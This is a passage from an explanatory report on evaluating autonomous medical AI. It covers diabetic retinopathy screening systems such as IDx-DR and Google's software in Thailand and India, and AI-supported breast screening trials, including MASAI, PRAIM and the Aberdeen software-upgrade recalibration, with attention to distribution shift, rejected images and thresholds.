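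A negative result receives less human review than a positive one. A positive result sends the patient to an eye doctor, who examines the eyes before treating anything, so a false positive usually leads to one unnecessary visit. After a negative result, the clinic advises the patient to repeat the test later. No specialist looks at the photographs, and the family doctor passes the result on without checking it against them, so this is unreviewed action, the top step of the ladder. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous medical AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability for those decisions.

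### A trial with pass marks fixed in advance

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary-care practices between January and July 2017. IDx, Abràmoff's company, paid for the trial, but the researchers had registered the plan publicly. An outside firm also locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

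The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, operated the system after four hours of training. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and also took a scan to measure the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The researchers used these grades as the reference standard for scoring IDx-DR.

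The researchers had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA beforehand. The formal statistical test was more lenient, requiring the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

The software passed the trial. Of the 819 participants with both a result and a grade, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. The main estimate of sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Specificity was 90.7% after a correction for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom the researchers recruited to get enough cases. The sensitivity estimate is above the 85% target, but the interval extends below it, so the trial established a sensitivity of at least about 82%.

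Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23, which seems a lot for a result nobody reviews. The missed cases were mostly less urgent, however, and the software flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. Ophthalmologists also missed many cases in three earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, where eye examinations caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same severity scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough. Many people with diabetes were also getting no examination at all.

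The FDA also counted on repeat testing. In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, it argues that retinopathy progresses slowly and that later tests offer more chances to catch a missed case. But repeat tests on the same person are not independent. In a separate study, three operators with two cameras put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time, so someone whom the software misses today would probably get the same wrong result tomorrow. Two tests in a row would probably miss more than the roughly 2% of cases expected if each test independently missed 13%. A test next year helps mainly because the disease may have become more visible by then, and only if the patient comes back.

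An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give likely reasons for the fall of ten percentage points. In the laboratory, experts had set the correct answers using the same photographs the software analyzed, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. The trial's reference photographs covered more than twice that area. The trial also used pictures taken by novices and enrolled patients as they came, which brought in more of the difficult cases.

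The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy by sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar or practice. Specificity was somewhat better in people over 65, perhaps because younger retinas reflect more light, which can resemble fatty deposits. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between groups. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, too few to draw any conclusion about sensitivity in that group.

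The subgroup results also leave out 73 people who completed the trial but lacked a software result, a grade, or both. Black participants made up 28% of those in the analysis but 47% of those left out. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but when the two shares are compared directly, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times. A group that gets fewer results benefits less from the software, even if the results it does get are equally accurate.

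### What each limit on use leaves out

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for patients and conditions like those in the trial. This intended use limits where the system may act alone, as an operational design domain does for a driverless car. Each limit excludes a type of distribution shift for which the trial provided little or no evidence.

| Limit | What it leaves out | How the error rate could change |
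|---|---|---|
| Adults with diagnosed diabetes | Children, and people who may not have diabetes | Younger eyes may look different (covariate shift); people without diabetes do not have the disease (prevalence shift) |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Known cases, including people with laser scars | More disease (prevalence shift) and marks left by treatment (covariate shift) |
| Stable patients without visual symptoms | People with blurred vision or floaters | More disease, so more of the negative results would be wrong (prevalence shift) |
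| Colour photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400 | Other cameras and scanned prints | Different colour, contrast and field of view (covariate shift) |
| Operators who follow the training programme | Untrained staff | More dark, blurred or badly aimed photographs (covariate shift) |
| Diabetic retinopathy only | Glaucoma and every other eye disease | The correct answer to the same photograph changes (concept shift) |

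The last limit, and the easiest for a busy clinic to forget, is that the software doesn't look for glaucoma. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. Missing that sign wasn't a software error, but a nurse who turns "not detected" into "your eyes are healthy" is making a claim that nobody tested.

Prevalence would vary even between clinics that respect every limit. Among the 500 participants whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar, 97 (19%) had more than mild retinopathy. At that prevalence and the trial's accuracy, about 69% of positive results and 97% of negative ones would be correct. As with the mole tool, lower prevalence would make positive results less reliable and negative ones more reliable. That suits IDx-DR, because eye doctors check only its positive results. Testing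 people who already had symptoms would raise prevalence and make the unchecked negative results less reliable.

The evidence needed to change a limit depends on the change. When the developer altered the software's interface, it ran a usability study with untrained operators and relied on the original trial for evidence of accuracy, according to a 2021 clearance summary on Innolitics. Pairing the system with a cheaper handheld camera required much more evidence. The new camera takes one photograph per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered trial at eight practices in 2023, again with FDA advice on its design.

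A clinic that works outside the limits still gets an answer from the software, but has no measured error rate for it. EyeArt, a rival system, expects photographs of both eyes with a 45-degree field of view, and the FDA has authorised it in the US only with named cameras. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, researchers cropped pictures from a wide-field camera to fit. The software also reported both eyes as ungradable whenever one was, so they uploaded the same image for both. Such workarounds do little harm in research, but in a clinic the resulting all-clear would look just like one from an ordinary test.

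Accuracy can also vary by population. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of screening programmes, mentions a system trained on Chinese patients' images that had lower specificity for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports a specificity of 68.5% for IDx-DR, far below the trial's 90.7%, and a sensitivity of 95.9%, which was higher than the trial's. Some of these differences come from the reference standard used to score the system, as they did with sepsis. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test of IDx-DR in which sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another.

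### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google began testing a similar system in Thailand in late 2018. The country had roughly 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks to come back. The software could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

The system had performed well in the laboratory. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk et al. (2018) had tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It caught about 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, with a specificity of about 96%. However, all of the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the test could not measure how often a nurse in a busy clinic would produce such an image.

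Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics and interviewed them. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which meant travel and time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected images plainly showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection could hold up the queue. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

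A test of accuracy would not have found these problems, because none of them was a wrong diagnosis. During the study, the researchers changed the procedure to restore human review where the software gave no result. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, and referred only the patients who needed it.

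Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the software's accuracy in 7,651 patients whom nine primary-care sites screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Clinics got the software's recommendation immediately, and a regional retina specialist also checked every image as a precaution. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists had the same specificity, within the margin of error, but a lower sensitivity of 84.8%.

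The software thus remained accurate when it moved from stored images to working clinics. A less sensitive reader can still catch some of its misses, but these figures weaken the case for making every patient wait weeks for a specialist's reading. Practical problems remain. The study excluded people whose eyes the clinics could not photograph, and 31.5% of patients were referred, some only because their images were ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 commentary in the *Lancet Digital Health*, noted that slow internet, operator errors and camera faults still had no validated solutions.

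### When the software refuses a photograph

A dark or blurred photograph can hide signs of disease, so requiring the software to give a result every time could produce a false all-clear. Rejecting such photographs avoids that mistake but leaves some patients without a result. It also improves the published accuracy, because researchers usually leave those patients out when they calculate sensitivity and specificity.

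Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease, and the software rejects the photographs of a quarter of the sick and a quarter of the healthy. At 87% sensitivity, it finds about 131 of the 150 sick people whose photographs it accepts. If everyone whose photographs were rejected then sees an eye doctor who makes no mistakes, the doctor finds the 50 sick people among them, and the programme catches 181 of the 200, or about 90%. If only half of them see the doctor, it catches 78%, and if none do, it catches 65%. The software's reported sensitivity is 87% in all three cases.

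In the IDx-DR trial, 96.1% of participants with a reference grade got a result. The operator made up to three attempts and, if those failed, used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils and made up to three more. Nearly a quarter of the participants needed the drops. Ten of the 33 people who still got no result had more than mild retinopathy, which is why the FDA's conditions include retesting such patients or sending them to an eye doctor.

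Ordinary clinics have often done much worse:

- *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) followed 1,716 patients, of whom only 66.7% got a result from IDx-DR. For 7.8% the clinic could not supply the four photographs, and for 25.5% the software could not analyse them.
- At Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5% of photographs from nine primary-care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics, as The Hospitalist reported in 2024. Every operator had received training, but some of the pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains.
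- A 2025 study of EyeArt, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, had almost no trouble. It used one camera under constant lighting, and 99.8% of its 1,996 images were gradable.

The spread is too wide for the software alone to explain. Temple's study leader suspected that some operators were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. Operators' performance in a trial, after four hours of training and with researchers watching, may be a poor guide to how a clinic's staff perform a year later. Temple's primary-care patients were also less likely to have follow-up appointments (58%, against 80% in the eye clinics). The places with the most refusals may be those where a referral is least likely to lead to an examination.

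When the software gives a result, recent findings on its accuracy are mostly good. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compared it with ophthalmologists' examinations and found a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% for severe retinopathy. Both fell when the researchers counted patients without a usable image. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of IDx-DR's findings of no retinopathy. The specialists judged the same photographs as the software and could not see disease beyond their edges, which limits comparison with the trial's one error in 23. In the same study, 209 of the 1,350 patients got no result.

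The largest check on a system already in use comes from India, where Google's software had screened about 600,000 people by 2023. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew random samples roughly once a quarter, 4,537 images in all, and had US ophthalmologists grade them. This sampling checked fewer than one in a hundred of the software's results, although at many sites a doctor also reviewed or examined the patient. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded all 146 of these cases high enough for a referral, including the few it graded too low.

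By the rule of three, no misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this serious, and 2% of that is more than 400. The sample also included only images on which all three graders had reached agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

The Indian software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable, so it rejected some that a doctor could have read. It gave no result for 32.5% of people over 60, against 14.9% of younger people, possibly because older patients more often have cataracts and pupils that do not widen fully. Google had set the quality threshold high to keep the diagnoses accurate. A lower threshold would spare some elderly patients a journey but would let in worse photographs.

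Rejecting too few images is also risky. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested another program at a public clinic in India. The program accepted 99.5% of images, while a human grader rejected 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The program detected only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sight. Poor images may not explain all of those misses, but a clinic that judged the program by its low rejection rate would have rated it highly despite them.

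Comparable American data are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) repeats the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. However, Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million US patients that contained only 3,440 billed uses of any FDA-approved system of this type between 2019 and 2023. New systems continue to appear with supporting trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of one, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

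### What experts want from future trials

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, published by Nichol, Youssef and colleagues in August 2026, is a Delphi study, which seeks agreement among experts through repeated surveys and discussion. The researchers examined how seven established principles of research ethics, such as scientific validity, fair selection of participants and informed consent, should apply when an AI system works without a specialist. Their example was a trial of autonomous eye screening in young people with diabetes, whom the FDA's 2018 authorisation did not cover.

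Fourteen American experts from ophthalmology, bioethics, AI, health policy, clinical research, industry and patient advocacy took part over six months. Twelve answered open questions about the example. The researchers turned the answers into statements, and ten of the experts rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers counted 80% agreement as consensus. Thirteen experts then joined a final online discussion, which produced nine recommendations.

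Several of the recommendations concern distribution shift. Before enrolling anyone, researchers should describe how the training data differ from the people in the trial. The trial should include sites like the clinics that will use the system, and researchers should check whether it performs differently across them. The analysis plan should name the subgroups in advance and state how large a performance gap between them would lead to changes, extra monitoring or a decision not to deploy. Other recommendations ask for a comparison with existing care, evidence that patients can get treatment after a positive result, and attention to costs, existing inequalities, consent and the views of patients and clinicians.

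The panel agreed that it is hard to know whether an AI system will work at other sites and in other populations. It split evenly on whether this makes AI different from other medical interventions. Some members also feared that cheap screening could create a lower tier of care, since an ophthalmologist checks for several diseases and the software checks for only one. The panel's fourteen members all came from one country and cannot represent the whole field. Abràmoff, one of the study's co-authors, is a director of and consultant to the company that sells IDx-DR. The panel's agreement is a judgement about what trials should measure and is not evidence that trials of this type protect patients better.

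Still, the recommendations reveal two gaps in the 2017 trial. It took place in the right setting and named its subgroups in advance, but its pass marks applied only to the overall results, so a large difference between subgroups would not by itself have made the trial fail. It also did not measure whether people who tested positive then saw an eye doctor. The trial in young people that the panel considered was designed to measure this by randomly assigning patients to the software or to a referral for an ordinary eye examination.

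## Breast screening: randomised trials and a software upgrade

A randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of the work of reading breast scans. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms every two or three years, looking for cancers too small to feel. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's images (her mammogram), a practice called double reading. If they disagree, or if both suspect cancer, the case is usually discussed to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

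A second reader catches some cancers that the first missed, but doubles the work, and Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. Only about five to ten women in a thousand have a cancer that screening finds, so second readers spend nearly all their time confirming normal results. Double reading still misses some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Germany's programme detects about 70% of cancers. Many of the others are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

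### Four roles for the AI

Programmes can give the AI more or less authority. From least to most:

1. Extra look: radiologists read every scan as usual, and the AI marks suspicious areas or flags scans that they passed. A radiologist decides what to do about each flag.
2. Sorting: the AI's risk score decides whether one radiologist or two read the scan.
3. Replacing the second reader: one radiologist reads every scan and the AI gives the other opinion. If they disagree, the case goes to discussion.
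4. Clearing: the AI classifies a scan as normal and nobody looks at it.

The AI only advises when it provides an extra look at a scan, but it acts without human review when it clears one. Sorting scans and replacing the second reader give it similar authority, because one person still sees every scan. It has slightly more authority as a second reader, because its opinion counts towards the decision on the woman's case, while sorting only affects who looks at her scan.

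Some evidence supports each role. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used an AI for an extra look at 10,889 women's scans in Aberdeen. It flagged 1,345 scans that two radiologists had passed. Radiologists reviewed the flagged scans and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. The same paper cites ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women. MASAI, the randomised trial, tested sorting combined with an extra look.

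### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 105,934 women had scans at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Software randomly assigned each scan to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading only after the scan was complete, so neither the woman nor the person operating the machine knew her group. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each reading session to decide which group's scans to read.

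In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were supposed to display the marks only after reading the scan unaided. It gave an extra warning for about the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the warning was obviously wrong.

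*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results on interval cancers from at least two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
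| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, but only seven of the extra recalls were false alarms.

Because scans were randomly assigned, the groups had similar women, machines and dates. The difference in detection must come from the new procedure or from luck, and luck would produce a gap this large in only about two of every thousand trials. A before-and-after study could not separate the AI's effect from the effect of, for example, a new camera or an older population. The trial also measured how radiologists behaved once they saw the scores, which tests on stored images cannot do. Hernström and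 colleagues hoped that high scores would make readers more alert and that low scores would make them less inclined to recall healthy women.

Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never cause harm, and treating those exposes women to unnecessary surgery. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade type, which is reassuring. A larger problem is that the count of detected cancers leaves out every cancer that the readers missed.

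### Why interval cancers matter

A woman who isn't recalled doesn't have a biopsy, so if the AI gives a visible tumour a low score and the only radiologist reading the scan misses it, the screening records show her as healthy. The mistake is discovered when she notices a lump and a doctor diagnoses cancer. Researchers can then use a cancer registry to link the diagnosis to her scan. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, although it took years longer to measure than detection.

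The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed. NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* reported the 12% fall, but that was a difference of 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading at preventing interval cancers, but weak evidence that it is better.

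The case for superiority rests more on sensitivity, which here is the share of known cancers that screening found. It was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. But randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the most likely reason that 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group is that similar cancers in the control group were still undiagnosed. Some of those will be found at the next screening, perhaps larger, and others may never harm the woman. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity.

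Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because many were not visible on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the share was similar in Sweden, and only the visible cancers depend on who reads the scan, a 20% rise in all interval cancers would mean about 64% more cancers that a reader could have caught. The 20% margin is therefore more lenient than it sounds. The results show no sign of such a rise, though, as the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

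### What the Swedish result supports

The MASAI trial justifies replacing two readers with one for most scans in programmes like southern Sweden's. All the scans came from one model of GE Healthcare machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 scans a year. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards, and a single reader in a country with different recall habits might respond to the scores differently.

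The trial does not support letting the AI recall women by itself, because the low false-alarm rate depended on radiologists rejecting most of what the AI flagged. The AI gave 3,800 scans a score of 10, more than three times the number of women the radiologists recalled. Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of even the women whose scans had the extra warning.

It also does not support clearing scans unread, since a radiologist looked at every low-scoring scan. If the radiologist caught cancers that the AI had scored low, the good results are partly due to that human reading.

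The result is also specific to version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%, while both versions gave that score to roughly 45% of interval cancers. This looks like an improvement, but under MASAI's rule a change in scores also changes which women's scans get a second reader.

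### Germany's rollout

The PRAIM study covered many more machines and readers, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI, made by Vara, whose staff were among the researchers, tagged about 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of scans normal, the software displayed a warning and prompted a second look. Radiologists still read every scan, so the AI had less authority than in MASAI.

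After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with the AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it.

The adjustment matters a lot because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI's viewing software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to scans that could plausibly have been read in either viewer, judging by who the radiologists were and whether the AI had tagged the scan as normal.

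In the raw figures, detection was only about 8% higher with the AI, and recall was also higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Weighting more than doubled the increase in detection and turned the rise in recall into a small fall. This correction may well be right, and the detection result persisted under several other methods. But the design cannot rule out that radiologists chose when to use the viewer for reasons the researchers did not record. A radiologist might have used it less for difficult scans within the large group not tagged normal, or more when rested. A check in which the true effect should have been zero gave an estimate of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. That interval is consistent with no remaining bias, but also with a bias more than half the size of the reported effect.

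PRAIM is most useful for showing that detection rose across age groups, breast densities and screening rounds, during a period in which Vara updated its AI models three times. MASAI's randomised comparison also found higher detection, which makes PRAIM's result more credible. The published PRAIM study followed women for at least 200 days, which is too short to count interval cancers.

The "normal" tag may also have affected how carefully radiologists read the scans. Those using the AI viewer typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or warning. Among scans that the AI classed as normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000), while radiologists in the control group found 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000). The difference could be due to chance or to which scans radiologists chose to read in which viewer. It could also have arisen because a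 reassuring tag made readers less watchful. If so, one human reading after a low score is worth less than an independent one.

### The upgrade in Aberdeen

An AI's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a program called Mia on 55,916 stored scans taken by the Aberdeen screening service between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each scan a number between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the number reaches a threshold. At the threshold its maker, Kheiron, had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

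Mia still ranked the scans well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its threshold was wrong for these machines, a Hologic model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. Kheiron used some of the local scans to calculate a new threshold, 0.2938, and this revealed a second problem. On four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on a particular date and stayed high. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

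An upgrade can have this effect in a few steps:

1. The machine's software turns the X-ray signal into a picture. A new version may change the contrast or sharpness, although the breast is the same.
2. The AI learned from pictures with the old look, so the new picture can get a different score. Suppose the upgrade adds 0.10 to every score.
3. The threshold stays where it was. Of 1,000 healthy women, say that 100 scored above 0.29 before the upgrade and another 200 scored between 0.19 and 0.29. All 300 are now above the line, and the recall rate among healthy women has tripled.
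4. Most scans with cancer were already far above the threshold, so the AI finds few extra cancers in return.

In this invented example, every score moves by the same amount, so the order of the scans stays the same and the AUC does not change. Someone who monitored only the AUC would see nothing wrong. This is covariate shift, because the pictures changed but the correct answers did not.

The real figures from Aberdeen were these:

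| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate at a threshold of 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First radiologist's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| Recalibrated threshold | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The machines were upgraded at different times, and each machine's recall rate rose when it was upgraded, so a change in the women screened is unlikely to explain the rise. The human readers read the new images without losing accuracy.

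Kheiron recalibrated Mia by choosing a separate threshold for each software version. With both thresholds in place, Mia's recall rate was 13.0% on the scans that Kheiron had not used for calibration. It flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86.1% for the first radiologist, who recalled 5.4% of women. The UK standard for double reading is a recall rate below 9%, so even the recalibrated AI recalled too many women to make recall decisions by itself.

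Choosing a good threshold requires scans with known cancers, which are slow to collect. Too few had accumulated since the upgrade, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 more. At Aberdeen's rate of about eight detected cancers per 1,000 scans, a service would need about 4,300 new scans to find that many cancers. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues doubted that many centres had enough data or expertise to recalibrate on their own, and suggested national datasets for this.

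Nobody was harmed in Aberdeen, because the scans were old and the women already had their results. Staff in a live programme would soon notice recall rates of 30%. If an upgrade lowered the scores instead, the problem would be harder to notice and more dangerous. The AI would flag fewer women, which would look like an improvement, but some of those it stopped flagging would have cancer. Fewer scans would get a second reader in a programme like MASAI's, and more would get no reader at all in a programme that clears scans unread.

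### Recalibrating a live system

London screening services later met the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 stored mammograms. The system's recall rate was 6.3% on images from an older Hologic mammography machine and 10.9% on images from the newer model, which was also used in Aberdeen. The team then ran a silent trial at 12 sites in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds based on scans from around 2016. At the two services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

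The researchers reset the thresholds after about two weeks. They could not wait for cancer outcomes, so they aimed for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. At one service, the AI's rate fell to 6.7%, which met the target because the readers' rate was then 4.7%. At the other, where the readers' rate was also 4.7%, the AI's fell only to 10%.

A recall rate is quick to measure, but it can rise either because the images have changed or because more women have cancer. If more women have cancer, raising the threshold would cause cancers to be missed. In the London trial, cancers were detected at a higher rate after the reset than before it. Numbers varied a lot from week to week, and the whole trial included only 73 cancers, so a loss of sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

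Setting the threshold locally before launch would avoid some of this. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) describes a developer's plan to do this with 10,000 cases from each NHS centre. But when de Vries, Lip and colleagues returned to Aberdeen with a newer version of Mia in 2023, time and governance constraints prevented them from recalibrating first, as Kheiron had advised, and the AI flagged 14.6% of women. The researchers also paused changes to the mammography machines for the seven months of the study, which a hospital can't do for the life of a screening programme.

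### Before scans go unread

Several researchers have estimated what would happen if AI cleared the low-risk scans. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. In this scenario, reading work fell by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and detection was still 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading. In the whole study, radiologists had found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged normal, about one in 5,800. Readers using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on such a scan, so two radiologists would each spend roughly 63 hours reading these scans for every cancer found. A programme short of staff might find more cancers by spending those hours on suspicious scans.

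But those 45 are only the cancers that radiologists caught, so the recalculation leaves out any tumour that both the AI and the readers missed. It also assumes that readers who could see the tag found every cancer that careful reading would have found. Data on interval cancers among the women with "normal" scans would show what was missed.

A Spanish trial has since tested clearing more directly. Researchers led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and put each woman's scan through both ordinary double reading and an AI procedure. In the AI procedure, the system classed low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, this cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but it also raised recalls by 14.8% and did not meet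 the trial's criterion for recalls. Detection rose with standard mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that the procedure "may be safe and effective".

The parallel design shows which radiologist-detected cancers the AI would have cleared, but radiologists also read every scan as usual, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Comparing interval cancers fairly would take a trial that randomly assigned women either to double reading or to a procedure in which radiologists did not read the scans the AI cleared. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to test for a 20% increase in interval cancers, and a trial of this riskier step should probably use a stricter margin and more women.

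A programme would also need a way to notice later changes in the AI's accuracy. Checking a sample of the cleared scans would not be enough. If the AI cleared 60,000 scans a year and radiologists read one in twenty of them, they would see 3,000 scans and, at PRAIM's rate, expect to find one cancer every two years. The miss rate could quadruple without the sample clearly showing it, and the missed cancers would take two years or more to show up as interval cancers. The programme can check every day what share of each machine's scans the AI clears. A sudden change in that share after a software upgrade should be a reason to send the machine's scans back to human readers until someone has checked the threshold. De Vries, Lip and colleagues also suggest scanning artificial breasts, which stay the same from one upgrade to the next.

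Countries differ on whether to use AI in breast screening. Denmark's Capital Region already uses it routinely, and de Vries, Lip and colleagues cite a 33.5% fall in reading workload there. Kelly and colleagues note that UK rules still require two human readers. According to the University of Glasgow, the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast programme and considers the evidence insufficient in both quality and quantity.

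## Police facial recognition: error rates by group and rare targets

In police facial recognition, the same threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups of people, much as one threshold in Aberdeen produced very different recall rates before and after a software upgrade.

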